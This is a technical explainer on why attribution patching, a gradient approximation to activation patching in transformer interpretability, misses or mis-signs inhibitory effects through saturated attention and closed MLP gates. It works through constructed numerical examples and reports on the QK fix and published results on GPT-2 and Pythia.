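# When gradient-based attribution patching fails: saturated attention, closed gates and missed inhibition

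## What attribution patching estimates and how inhibition appears in it

Attribution patching is a mechanistic interpretability technique for finding which internal parts of a language model are responsible for a given answer. It approximates a more exact method, activation patching, which replaces the output of one part of the model with the value that part takes on a different prompt, runs the rest of the model and records how the answer changes. One such experiment takes little compute, but a large model has billions of parts to test. Attribution patching estimates all of the results from a single gradient by assuming that the model responds linearly to every change. Real models are nonlinear, so the estimate can be too small, near zero or have the wrong sign. All of these errors can occur for components that suppress the correct answer.

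### The parts of the model and the test task

The models discussed here are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token of the prompt. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

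Attention heads and MLPs do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. At position $i$ it computes a query vector $q_i$, compares it with a key vector $k_j$ from each position $j$ up to its own, and turns the resulting scores into weights with a softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query vector. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the head outputs a weighted sum of the value vectors from the positions it compared. If one score is much larger than the others, its weight is close to one and barely changes when the query or key changes slightly. This is called saturation.

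An MLP works on each position separately. In a gated MLP, each unit computes two linear signals from the residual stream, a gate $g$ and a second signal $u$, and outputs

$$h = \phi(g)\,u$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinearity that is close to zero for strongly negative $g$. The unit is then off, whatever the value of $u$.

A node is a component at a token position, such as one head's output at the last token. An edge is the direct connection from one node to a later one. Patching an edge changes only the input that the later node receives from the earlier one. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so patching each edge separately takes even more compute than patching each node.

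Much of the work on patching uses one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it to trace how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, picks the right name to end a sentence. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model should continue with "Mary". The main score was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. More recently, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the task because the right answer is a single token and the template varies in controlled ways.

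### The exact effect

Activation patching needs a clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs, and a corrupted prompt that differs from it in some chosen respect. For the IOI example, Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the gradient method, makes the corrupted prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. A researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations, runs it on the clean prompt and records the metric, then runs the clean prompt again with one node overwritten by its saved corrupted value. All later layers recompute as usual. Write $a$ for the node's clean activation, $a'$ for its corrupted activation, and $m(\cdot)$ for the metric of the clean run as a function of that one activation. The effect is

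$$E = \text{metric(patched)} - \text{metric(clean)} = m(a') - m(a)$$

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what this number measures. A component that has the same activation on both prompts gets an effect of exactly zero, however much the model depends on it. With the John and Mary pair, any component that only encodes that the next word should be a name therefore gets an effect of zero.

The result of patching also depends on its direction. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) inserts corrupted activations into the clean run, as in the formula above. The reverse procedure inserts clean activations into the corrupted run to find which of them restore the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a toy circuit to show that the two can disagree. Suppose a component C is active if A or B is active. Corrupting A alone leaves C active,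 because B still supplies the signal, whereas restoring A alone in the corrupted run reactivates C. If C needs both A and B, corrupting A alone turns C off, but restoring A alone doesn't reactivate it. Wang and colleagues found redundancy of the first type in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over copying the name only after the heads that normally copy it are knocked out.

Activation patching can therefore give a low score to a component that contributes to the model's computation. This is a limit of the exact measurement. Here, accuracy means only how closely the gradient-based estimate matches the patching result, so an attribution estimate that reproduces the low score is accurate.

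### The first-order estimate

The derivation is a Taylor expansion of $m$ around the clean activation:

$$m(a') = m(a) + (a'-a)^{\top}\nabla m(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a'-a)^{\top}H\,(a'-a) + \dots$$

The gradient $\nabla m(a)$ is the slope of the metric with respect to each element of the activation, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change. Subtracting $m(a)$ from both sides gives the exact effect on the left. Attribution patching keeps the first term on the right and drops the rest:

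$$\hat{E} = (a'-a)^{\top}\nabla m(a)$$

Attribution patching subtracts the clean activation from the corrupted activation, multiplies the difference element by element by the gradient at the clean activation, and sums the products.

Suppose a component outputs a single number $a$, and the metric depends on it as $m(a) = 4 + a - a^2$. The output is $a = 1$ on the clean prompt and $a' = 2$ on the corrupted prompt, so the exact effect is $m(2) - m(1) = 2 - 4 = -2$. The slope at the clean value is $1 - 2a = -1$ and the activation rises by 1, so the estimate is $-1$, which has the right sign but half the right size. The missing $-1$ is the second-order term, which is half the second derivative times the squared change, or $\frac{1}{2}(-2)(1)^2 = -1$.

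Attribution patching is less accurate than exact patching, but it takes far less compute. Exact patching takes one forward pass per node, on top of the runs that supply the clean and corrupted values. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, and averaging over many prompt pairs multiplies the number of passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes, which supply $a$ and $a'$ for every node, and one backward pass, which supplies every gradient, plus a little arithmetic per node. Nanda compared the two methods for the heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The model has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, counting the backward pass as two, so it needs roughly 1/30,000 as much compute.

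The same formula works for an edge, with the change in the earlier node's output as the difference and the gradient taken at the later node's input.

### Where the method came from

Before gradient estimates of this type were used in interpretability, engineers used them to decide which parts of a network to delete, since testing every deletion was too slow. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) used a Taylor expansion to approximate the change in the loss from removing a feature map of an image network. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) scored attention heads by the model's sensitivity to masking them, which takes one forward and one backward pass. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) writes that head score as the absolute value of gradient times activation. Apart from the sign,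 this is the attribution-patching formula with zero in place of the corrupted activation.

The pruning criterion of Molchanov and colleagues treats feature maps as dispensable when the loss has a near-zero gradient with respect to them. Attribution patching interprets near-zero gradients the same way, but a saturated attention weight or a closed gate can also produce them.

Nanda developed attribution patching in a project at Anthropic in February and March 2022 and later wrote it up as incomplete work. He first compared its estimates with exact patching on IOI in GPT-2 small, inserting clean activations into the corrupted run and taking the gradient on the corrupted run. The approximation was bad for the first MLP layer and the whole residual stream, but good for the other MLP layers, the outputs of attention layers, and individual heads and their queries, keys, values and attention patterns.

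Nanda attributes the bad cases to the size of the change. Overwriting the entire residual stream at a position is a large change, and a linear approximation is most accurate for small ones. LayerNorm, which rescales the stream before each component receives it, adds to the error. It cancels any change in the stream's overall length, so the gradient is zero for the part of a patch that points along the stream. Nanda had expected attribution patching to work almost perfectly on the stream near the end of the network, but LayerNorm made it inaccurate there too. The first MLP of GPT-2 small seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, and there is little reason for the model to behave linearly between one token's embedding and another's.

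These results come from a first look at one task in a small model. Nanda guessed that the method would do badly where a few crucial attention weights start very close to zero or one. The favourable result for queries and keys did not hold in the larger models that Kramár and colleagues tested.

### The sign of an inhibitory effect

A higher metric here always means more support for the correct answer, and an inhibitory component is one whose activity lowers the metric. Wang and colleagues found such heads in the IOI circuit, and Heimersheim and Nanda describe these "negative components" as a standing problem for judging whether a circuit is complete. When we patch corrupted activations into the clean run, the sign of the effect depends on whether the component raises or lowers the metric and on whether it is active on the clean or the corrupted prompt.

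| Component | Active on the clean prompt, so the patch switches it off | Inactive on the clean prompt, so the patch switches it on |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the correct answer | Negative effect | Positive effect |
| Inhibits the correct answer | Positive effect | Negative effect |

The sign of an effect is not enough to identify an inhibitory component, because a negative effect may come from removing support or from adding inhibition. To tell these apart, a researcher has to look at the activations on both prompts. A patch can also do more than switch a component on or off. With the John and Mary pair, a head that copies the correct name on the clean prompt copies the other name on the corrupted one, so the patch reverses the head's contribution instead of removing it. Wang and colleagues took their replacement activations from prompts with three unrelated names, which is closer to switching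 the head off.

Published results use other sign conventions. Nanda patches in the opposite direction, so his signs are reversed. Kramár and colleagues use the negative log probability of the correct token, where higher is worse, and rank nodes by absolute value. Ranking this way suits their goal of finding large effects, but it discards the signs, so the ranking cannot show whether an estimate has the right one.

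Even exact patching can miss inhibition when the metric is probability. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored clean activations in corrupted IOI runs where the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03. Restoring an inhibitory head could lower that average by at most 0.03, and one of the two known inhibitory heads fell below their detection threshold. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference instead. Patching into the clean run can hide inhibition too, because if "Mary" already has a probability of 0.98, removing an inhibitory component can add at most 0.02. The logit difference has no such floor or ceiling, and it is close to linear in the final residual stream, which suits a first-order estimate. It can rise because the correct name's logit rises or because the other name's logit falls, and Heimersheim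 and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

### Three kinds of error

A false negative is a component with a large true effect and an estimate near zero. An underestimate has the right sign but is too small, and a sign flip has the wrong sign. The invented component above produces all three errors, depending on its clean activation. In the first three rows, the patch raises its activity to 2 and lowers the metric. The last row reverses the patch in the first row.

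| Clean activation | Corrupted activation | Exact effect | Slope at the clean value | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | Underestimate |
| 0.5 | 2 | −2.25 | 0 | 0 | False negative |
| 0 | 2 | −2 | +1 | +2 | Sign flip |
| 2 | 1 | +2 | −3 | +3 | Overestimate |

The exact effects in the first three rows are nearly the same, but the slope differs at the point where the researcher takes the gradient. Swapping the two prompts in the last row triples the size of the estimate without changing the size of the exact effect. An inhibitory component can therefore look weak when a patch switches it on and strong when a patch switches it off.

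The harm each error does depends on how the researcher uses the estimates. Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to choose which components to test exactly, and Kramár and colleagues use it that way, testing nodes one by one from the largest absolute estimate down. An overestimate then wastes one forward pass. A false negative ranks so low that no one tests it. An underestimated component may still be tested if the researcher runs enough tests. A component whose estimate has the wrong sign but is as large as the one in the table still ranks near the top, and the exact test corrects the sign. If the researcher skips the test and uses the estimates directly, they will conclude that this component supports the answer it suppresses.

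## Saturated attention: vanishing gradients at queries and keys, and the QK fix

When a head's attention is saturated, the gradients at its query and keys are close to zero, yet patching one of them can still move the attention elsewhere and change the answer a lot. Kramár and colleagues identify this as one of two common causes of false negatives in attribution patching. Their correction, the QK fix, recomputes the softmax instead of approximating it.

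### The slope of an attention weight

Take one query, at position $i$, and patch only the key at position $j$. The score $s_{ij}$ changes and the query's other scores stay the same, because they involve other keys. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{s_{ij}}$ turns the attention weight into a sigmoid:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad g = s_{ij} - \ln\sum_{l\neq j} e^{s_{il}}$$

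The gap $g$ measures how far the score lies above the combined scores of all the other tokens. With only two tokens it is the difference between their scores. Writing $p$ for the weight, the slope is

$$\frac{dp}{dg} = p(1-p)$$

The slope is largest, at 0.25, when the weight is one half. It falls to 0.09 at a weight of 0.9 and to 0.0099 at 0.99. For a large gap $g$, the slope is roughly $e^{-g}$, so each further unit of gap divides it by about 2.7. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) describes the same problem in training, where gradients vanish for all tokens once one score dominates.

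In a constructed example, a head compares two tokens, and on the clean prompt token 1's attention score before the softmax is 8 higher than token 2's. Patching the key of token 1 lowers this gap to −2, so the attention weight on token 1 falls from 0.9997 to 0.1192, a change of about −0.88. The linear estimate of this change is only about −0.0034, which is the slope at the clean value (0.9997 × 0.000335, or about 0.000335) multiplied by the change in gap of −10.

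Now suppose the head is inhibitory, so that it lowers the metric by 3 logits per unit of attention on token 1, while attention on token 2 has no effect. The patch removes most of the inhibition, so the exact effect is +2.64. The estimate is +0.01, about 260 times too small.

The gradient correctly predicts that a small change, such as lowering the gap from 8 to 7.9, would do almost nothing. But if all the other tokens together hold a small weight $\alpha$, the gap has to fall by about $\ln(1/\alpha)$ before they hold half of the attention, and the gradient at the starting point doesn't show whether the patch lowers it that far. The table shows four patches of the same constructed head.

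| Gap on the clean prompt | Gap after the patch | Exact change in weight | Linear estimate of the change | Exact effect on the metric | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2 | −0.880 | −0.0034 | +2.64 | +0.010 |
| −8 | 2 | +0.880 | +0.0034 | −2.64 | −0.010 |
| −2 | 8 | +0.880 | +1.050 | −2.64 | −3.15 |
| 8 | 6 | −0.0021 | −0.0007 | +0.006 | +0.002 |

The second row shows a head that ignores the token on the clean prompt and attends to it after the patch. Saturation near zero hides the inhibition that the patch switches on as completely as saturation near one hides the inhibition that the patch switches off. The third row reverses the first and gives an overestimate of about 19%. It implies an attention weight of 1.17, which is impossible for a softmax, but an error of this size would not keep the node off a shortlist. The last row gives another underestimate, but the exact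 effect is so small that missing it does no harm. Saturation therefore causes a serious false negative only when the clean weight is in the flat region and the patched weight is outside it.

None of this is specific to inhibition. If the head wrote +3 logits instead of −3, every effect and estimate in the table would change sign but keep its size.

### When the estimate gets the sign wrong

With one query and one patched key, the softmax can't reverse the sign of an estimate. The weight on the patched token always rises with its score, and the other tokens share the remaining attention in fixed proportions, so a small change in the score moves the head's output in the same direction as a large one.

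Every later query uses the same key, however, so the effects of patching the key add up across queries. Suppose a query at another position also uses the key in the example, and the patch lowers the gap there from 1 to −1. The attention weight at that position falls by 0.46, while the linear estimate is a fall of 0.39. If each unit of weight there adds 1 logit to the metric, this query contributes −0.46 to the exact effect and −0.39 to the estimate. Adding the saturated query gives an exact effect of +2.18 and an estimate of −0.38. The estimate has the wrong sign because it omits almost all of the saturated query's contribution, which is the larger of the two.

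Patching a query can flip the sign at a single position because it changes all the scores at once. In a second constructed example, a head compares three tokens, where a unit of attention on the first, second and third contributes +1, 0 and −1 to the metric, respectively. The patch changes the scores from (0, 5, −4) to (2, 5, 8).

| Token | Contribution per unit of attention | Clean score | Patched score | Clean weight | Patched weight |
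|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | 0.0067 | 0.0024 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.9932 | 0.0473 |
| 3 | −1 | −4 | 8 | 0.0001 | 0.9503 |

On the clean prompt, the head attends almost entirely to the neutral token and contributes +0.007. After the patch, it attends to the token that lowers the metric and contributes −0.948, so the exact change is about −0.95.

For a head whose contribution to the metric is $f = \sum_l A_l v_l$, the first-order estimate of this change is

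$$\sum_l A_l\,(v_l - f)\,\Delta s_l$$

Token 1 adds 0.0067 × 0.993 × 2, or +0.0133, and token 3 adds 0.00012 × (−1.007) × 12, or −0.0015. The total is about +0.012. Token 3's score rises six times as much as token 1's, but its clean weight is about 55 times smaller, so token 1 determines the sign. The estimate implies that the patch slightly helps the correct answer, when it actually switches on strong inhibition. Ranking nodes by absolute value doesn't help here, because the estimate is also about 80 times too small.

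The gradient also vanishes when several tokens share the attention and have nearly the same $v_l$, because the brackets in the formula are then close to zero even though the weights are not. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) analyses this case. Exact patching of one of those scores also gives a small effect, since attention only moves between interchangeable tokens. The small estimate is therefore accurate by the standard used here.

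### How the QK fix works

The QK fix lies between exact patching and attribution patching: it computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only from there on.

Backpropagation already passes through the attention weights, so the gradient of the metric with respect to each weight is available without extra work. Write it as

$$G_{ij} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

evaluated on the clean run. In the two-token example, $G$ is −3 for token 1 and 0 for token 2. It stays large in the saturated state, because the gradient vanishes only on its way back through the softmax.

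For queries the procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its queries $q'_i$.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, save the keys $k_j$ and the weights $A_{ij}$, and run one backward pass to get $G_{ij}$.
3. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the weights $A^{\text{patch}}_{ij}$ that the head would have after the patch.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by its gradient and add up the products:

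$$\hat{E}_{\text{query}}(i) = \sum_j \left(A^{\text{patch}}_{ij} - A_{ij}\right) G_{ij}$$

In the two-token example this gives −0.88 × −3 = +2.64. In the three-token example the weights change by −0.0043, −0.9459 and +0.9502, and multiplying these by +1, 0 and −1 and adding the products gives −0.95. The fix gives the exact effect in both examples because the metric there is linear in the attention weights.

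Keys need one more sum. Replacing the key at position $j$ changes the attention of every query from position $j$ onward, so the estimate covers all of those rows. With $A^{(j)}_{il}$ for the weights after only key $j$ has changed,

$$\hat{E}_{\text{key}}(j) = \sum_{i \ge j}\,\sum_l \left(A^{(j)}_{il} - A_{il}\right) G_{il}$$

Computing this directly takes work proportional to the cube of the prompt length $T$, because there are $T$ keys to replace, up to $T$ queries that attend to each key, and up to $T$ weights to recompute for each query. For a 1,000-token prompt, that is on the order of a billion operations per head.

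In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues reduce the cost to the square of the prompt length. When key $j$ changes, the other tokens in a query's row keep their proportions to one another. If the weight on token $j$ falls, the rest of the row grows by a common factor. One number therefore describes the change of the whole row:

$$A^{(j)}_{il} - A_{il} = c_{ij}\,(\delta_{jl} - A_{il}), \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{A^{(j)}_{ij} - A_{ij}}{1 - A_{ij}}$$

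Here $\delta_{jl}$ is 1 when $l = j$ and 0 otherwise. The new weight on token $j$ comes from the sigmoid. Take the clean gap, add the change in the score and apply the sigmoid again. Substituting the row change into the key formula removes the inner sum:

$$\hat{E}_{\text{key}}(j) = \sum_{i \ge j} c_{ij}\,(G_{ij} - b_i), \qquad b_i = \sum_l A_{il}\,G_{il}$$

The average $b_i$ doesn't depend on which key changes, so the algorithm computes it once per query. The algorithm then needs only a fixed number of operations for each query-key pair, and the 1,000-token prompt has about a million pairs per head.

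Saturated attention makes the calculation sensitive to rounding errors. In the two-token example, $1 - A$ is about 0.000335, so $c$ is about −2,625 and the bracket is about −0.001. Their product is the correct +2.64, but a small rounding error in $1 - A$ would make the result wrong. The published algorithm works with logarithms of the weights to avoid this problem and overflow. Applying the QK fix to all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes of the model.

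### Results on the Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested the fix on four open language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Their attention nodes are the query, key, value and output of each head at each token position. In one of their prompt pairs, the clean prompt names the city Barcelona and the model has to fill in the country, while the corrupted prompt replaces Barcelona with Beijing.

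They patched the nodes of Pythia-12B exactly and compared each node's rank by true effect with its rank by estimate. Plain attribution patching produced many pronounced false negatives, especially among queries and keys. For many of those queries and keys, the patch also greatly changed some attention weight, which the researchers take as a sign of saturation. This is weak evidence on its own, because a query can affect the answer only by changing attention, so any important query would show such a change. The QK fix provides stronger evidence. It recomputes the softmax and leaves the rest of the estimate unchanged, and it greatly reduced the number of false negatives. Adding GradDrop, their correction for effects that cancel, reduced the number further, but most of the improvement on this prompt came from the QK fix, though they don't give a percentage.

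Kramár and colleagues define the cost of verified recall to measure how much compute a false negative adds, which a comparison of ranks doesn't show. A researcher first computes the estimates, then patches nodes exactly, in descending order of estimated effect size, until the $K$ nodes with the largest true effects have all been patched. The metric is the total compute for both steps, counted in forward passes. Excluding the passes used for the estimates, finding the top $K$ nodes would take $K$ passes if the estimates were perfect. If nine of the top ten nodes have estimates in the top 20 and the tenth ranks 3,000th, finding all ten takes 3,000 passes, while finding nine takes at most 20.

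To compare methods across models, they reduce the whole curve to one number. Let $C_K$ be the cost of finding the top $K$ nodes. The relative cost is a weighted geometric mean of $C_K/K$:

$$R = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{C_K}{K}}{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}}\right)$$

A value of 1 means that the nodes are in perfect order and the estimates took no compute. The weight $1/K$ gives the top 10 nodes about as much influence as the next 90.

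Attribution patching clearly did better on this measure than patching nodes in random order or patching groups of nodes together and inferring the individual effects. AtP\*, which is attribution patching with both the QK fix and GradDrop, recovered the important nodes of Pythia-12B with even less compute. The compute needed to recover only 90% of the important nodes showed that AtP\* still missed a small minority of them. In the comparison across model sizes, the QK fix alone can score better than full AtP\*, because GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer before any testing starts.

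The estimates were only somewhat less effective on a random pair of text passages, where the corrupted prompt isn't a careful control for the clean one. On a set of 120 IOI prompt pairs, attribution patching still worked well, especially with the QK fix. For attention nodes, the researchers recommend AtP\* on a single prompt pair. On a set of pairs, they recommend attribution patching with the QK fix but not GradDrop, because averaging over prompts reduces GradDrop's benefit.

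These results justify using the QK fix to build a shortlist, but they give much less information about inhibition. The ranking ignores signs, so the plots can't show whether the recovered queries and keys supported or suppressed the answer, or how often the fix corrected a sign. The researchers also present no evidence on how closely the estimated effect sizes match the true ones, and the experiments cover few prompt pairs and one model family.

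### Errors that remain after the softmax

The QK fix computes the exact change in attention, but it still uses the gradient $G$ from the clean run and so treats the metric as linear in that change. If the later layers are nonlinear, the corrected estimate can fail in the same way as the original.

A third constructed example puts two saturated heads in a row. The first is the two-token head from before, but it now affects the answer only through the second. The second head's score gap starts at 8 and falls by 10 for each unit of attention the first head loses. The second head writes −3 logits per unit of attention. The patch lowers the first head's attention weight by 0.88. This lowers the second head's gap from 8 to −0.80 and its attention weight from 0.9997 to 0.309.

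| Method | Effect on the metric |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | +2.07 |
| Attribution patching with the QK fix | +0.009 |
| Plain attribution patching | +0.00003 |

The fix makes the estimate about 260 times larger, but the estimate is still more than 200 times too small. This is because the gradient on the first head's attention weights passes back through the second softmax, where it nearly vanishes.

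In the node version, the fix also changes only the estimates for queries and keys. An MLP unit or head output in an earlier layer keeps its ordinary gradient, even if its entire effect comes from changing a later query. Suppose an earlier head's output moves the two-token head's gap from 8 to −2. After the fix, the estimate for the query or key it changes is +2.64, but the estimate for the earlier head is still +0.01. A large estimate for a query, with no comparable estimate in earlier layers, may therefore be a sign of this error.

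Real circuits contain such connections. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that keep the name-copying heads from attending to the repeated name by changing their queries. They call these S-inhibition heads, although the heads support the correct answer and are not inhibitory in the sense used here. An inhibitory component could also act through a later query.

Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the network after the patched component causes most of the error, and that corrections such as AtP\* are incomplete because they deal only with the nonlinearity next to that component. In one of their examples, head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 small on IOI ranks 7th by exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The patched node is the head's output, so the QK fix would not change this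 estimate.

Zhang and Wang's evidence doesn't show that the QK fix fails at queries and keys. They measured head outputs and MLP activations, and left AtP\* out of their comparison because it works on different nodes. They tested local corrections using the second derivative of an MLP unit's activation function, whereas the QK fix recomputes the softmax exactly. The softmax is the next operation after a query or key, and may well be the main source of error there. Their criticism does hold for most other nodes.

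A result in the Pythia experiments may point to errors in the later layers as well. On the IOI prompts, AtP\* approximated the exact effects notably worse when clean activations were patched into the corrupted run, rather than the reverse. Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation. AtP\* already recomputes the softmax for queries and keys, so the softmax they feed into directly can't account for errors at those nodes.

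### Correcting edges into queries and keys

An edge version of the QK fix, which Kramár and colleagues describe in an appendix, can correct the estimate for an earlier component that acts through a later query. It carries the change in the earlier component's output along the residual stream to the later head and computes how the head's query or key would change. It then recomputes the softmax with the changed query or key and multiplies the resulting change in attention by $G$, as before. If the earlier head in the example acts directly on the query, the estimate for that edge becomes +2.64.

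The corrected estimate takes more compute because each edge produces a different change in the query or key, so the softmax has to be redone for each one. Plain edge attribution needs one multiplication per dimension of the residual stream for each edge at each token. The fix multiplies this by

$$\min\left(\frac{T+1}{2},\; d_{\text{key}}\left(1+\frac{T+1}{2\,d_{\text{resid}}}\right)\right)$$

where $d_{\text{key}}$ is the length of a key vector and $d_{\text{resid}}$ that of the residual stream. The two terms correspond to two ways of ordering the same calculation. With vectors of length 128 and 4,096, the factor is 8 for a prompt of 15 tokens and about 144 for a prompt of 1,024. It applies only to edges that end in a query or key, but those are numerous. The appendix compares the costs of several variants and doesn't test their accuracy.

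An edge also covers only the direct path between two nodes. Suppose a component lowers a later head's gap by 5 directly and by another 5 through a head in between. Together, the two paths lower the gap from 8 to −2, and the component's exact effect is +2.64. The direct edge alone lowers the gap from 8 to 3, where the attention weight is still 0.95, so that edge's exact effect is only +0.14. The component can therefore look unimportant even though the corrected edge estimate is accurate. Patching the component itself would show its full effect.

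## Gated MLP units that are switched off

A closed gate in an MLP can cause the same kind of false negative as a saturated attention head. The unit's output barely responds to a small change in the gate signal, so the gradient is close to zero, but a patch that opens the gate can switch the unit fully on. Kramár and colleagues treat the two as one failure. With gated units, the estimate can also have the wrong sign, because the gate function often slopes slightly downwards on the closed side. Another complication is that the unit's output is a product of two signals, and a single patch can change both.

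### The two derivatives

The two common gated designs, SwiGLU and GeGLU, apply different nonlinearities to the gate signal. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of activation functions, defines SwiGLU with SiLU (also called swish) and GeGLU with GELU. The Qwen3 language models use SwiGLU (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, 2026), and the Gemma models use GeGLU.

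Here $g$ is again the gate signal of an MLP unit, not the gap between attention scores, and $u$ is the other signal, often called the up-projection. For SwiGLU, the unit's output is

$$h = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = g\,\sigma(g), \qquad \sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

The partial derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial g} = u\,\sigma(g)\left[1 + g\,(1-\sigma(g))\right], \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial u} = g\,\sigma(g)$$

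The derivative with respect to $u$ is the gate's output, so it vanishes when the gate is shut. The derivative with respect to $g$ vanishes when $u$ is zero. It also vanishes when $g$ is very negative, because $\sigma(g)$ then shrinks much faster than $|g|$ grows.

In a constructed example, the clean prompt gives $g = -6$ and $u = 2$, and the patch raises $g$ to 4 and leaves $u$ unchanged. SiLU rises from −0.015 to 3.928, so the unit's output rises by 2 × 3.943, or about 7.89. Attribution patching multiplies the slope of SiLU at −6, which is −0.0123, by $u$ and by the change in $g$ of 10, which gives an estimate of −0.25.

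Now suppose the unit is inhibitory, lowering the metric by 0.5 logits per unit of output. The patch then lowers the metric by 3.94 logits, but the estimated change is +0.12 logits. The estimate is about 32 times too small in magnitude and has the wrong sign, so it implies that the patch slightly helps the correct answer.

If $u$ also goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 7.86 and the exact effect on the metric is −3.93. The derivative with respect to $g$ is now exactly zero, because $u$ is zero on the clean prompt. The derivative with respect to $u$ is SiLU(−6), or −0.015, so the estimated change in output is −0.03 and the estimated effect is +0.015.

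### Where the error comes from

The exact change in a unit's output splits into three parts. Write $\Delta S$ for the change in SiLU from the clean gate to the patched gate:

$$\Delta h = \underbrace{u\,\text{SiLU}'(g)\,\Delta g + \text{SiLU}(g)\,\Delta u}_{\text{first-order estimate}} + \underbrace{u\left[\Delta S - \text{SiLU}'(g)\,\Delta g\right]}_{\text{curve of the gate function}} + \underbrace{\Delta S\,\Delta u}_{\text{product of the two changes}}$$

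A first-order estimate drops the last two parts. The error comes entirely from the curvature of the gate function when only $g$ changes, and entirely from the product of the two changes when $u$ starts at zero. The table shows how much each combination of changes matters for the constructed unit.

| Clean $g$, $u$ | Patched $g$, $u$ | Exact change in output | Estimated change | Exact effect on the metric | Estimated effect |
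|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 2 | 4, 2 | +7.89 | −0.25 | −3.94 | +0.12 |
| −6, 0 | 4, 2 | +7.86 | −0.03 | −3.93 | +0.01 |
| −6, 0 | 4, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −6, 0 | −6, 2 | −0.03 | −0.03 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| 1, 1 | 3, 3 | +7.84 | +3.32 | −3.92 | −1.66 |
| 4, 2 | −6, 2 | −7.89 | −21.05 | +3.94 | +10.53 |

The third and fourth rows patch $g$ and $u$ separately, starting from the same clean values as the second row. Both estimates are accurate, because opening the gate has no effect while $u$ is zero and raising $u$ has almost none while the gate is shut. The unit behaves like the component in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit that needs two inputs at once, so exact patching of either signal alone also gives a low score. The missing product is an error of attribution patching only when the patched node changes both signals, as an earlier attention head or the input to the whole MLP does.

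The product of the two changes can matter even when the gate is open. In the fifth row, the gate is open on both prompts, yet the estimate is less than half the exact effect. Nearly all of the missing amount comes from the product, which adds 4.25 to the change in output, while the curvature of SiLU adds only 0.27.

The last row reverses the first by closing an open gate. The estimate has the right sign but is 2.7 times too large. The gradient at $g = 4$ is slightly above one, and the estimate extends that slope to values of $g$ far below zero, where the real function flattens out. The estimate is therefore too large for closing this gate and too small for opening it, whereas saturated attention can hide an effect in either direction.

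Corrections for these errors include averaging gradients between the two prompts, adding a second-order term, and changing the backward rule for products. A second-order term taken at the clean point would help little in the second row, because its coefficient for the product is $\text{SiLU}'(g)$, which is also close to zero there.

### Gate functions that slope downwards

On the closed side, SiLU is near zero for very negative $g$, falls to a minimum of −0.28 at about $g = -1.28$ as $g$ increases, and then rises. GELU has the same shape, with a minimum of −0.17 at about $g = -0.75$. Below these points the slope is negative, so the gradient implies that raising the gate signal will lower the gate's output.

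The estimate has the right sign for a small change. For example, if the patch in the first example only raised $g$ from −6 to −4, SiLU would fall from −0.015 to −0.072. The estimate has the wrong sign only if the patch raises $g$ past the dip, to where SiLU is above its clean value. Starting from −6, that happens once $g$ exceeds about −0.03.

ReLU, an older activation function, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so its slope is exactly zero when the gate is closed. The estimate for any change in $g$ is then also zero, which is a false negative but not a sign flip. The next table compares the three functions in the same constructed unit, with $u = 2$, a write of −0.5 logits per unit of output, and a patch that sets $g$ to 4.

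| Clean $g$ | SiLU: exact | SiLU: estimate | GELU: exact | GELU: estimate | ReLU: exact | ReLU: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −3.94 | +0.12 | −4.00 | +0.0000004 | −4.00 | 0 |
| −4 | −4.00 | +0.42 | −4.00 | +0.004 | −4.00 | 0 |
| −2 | −4.17 | +0.54 | −4.05 | +0.51 | −4.00 | 0 |
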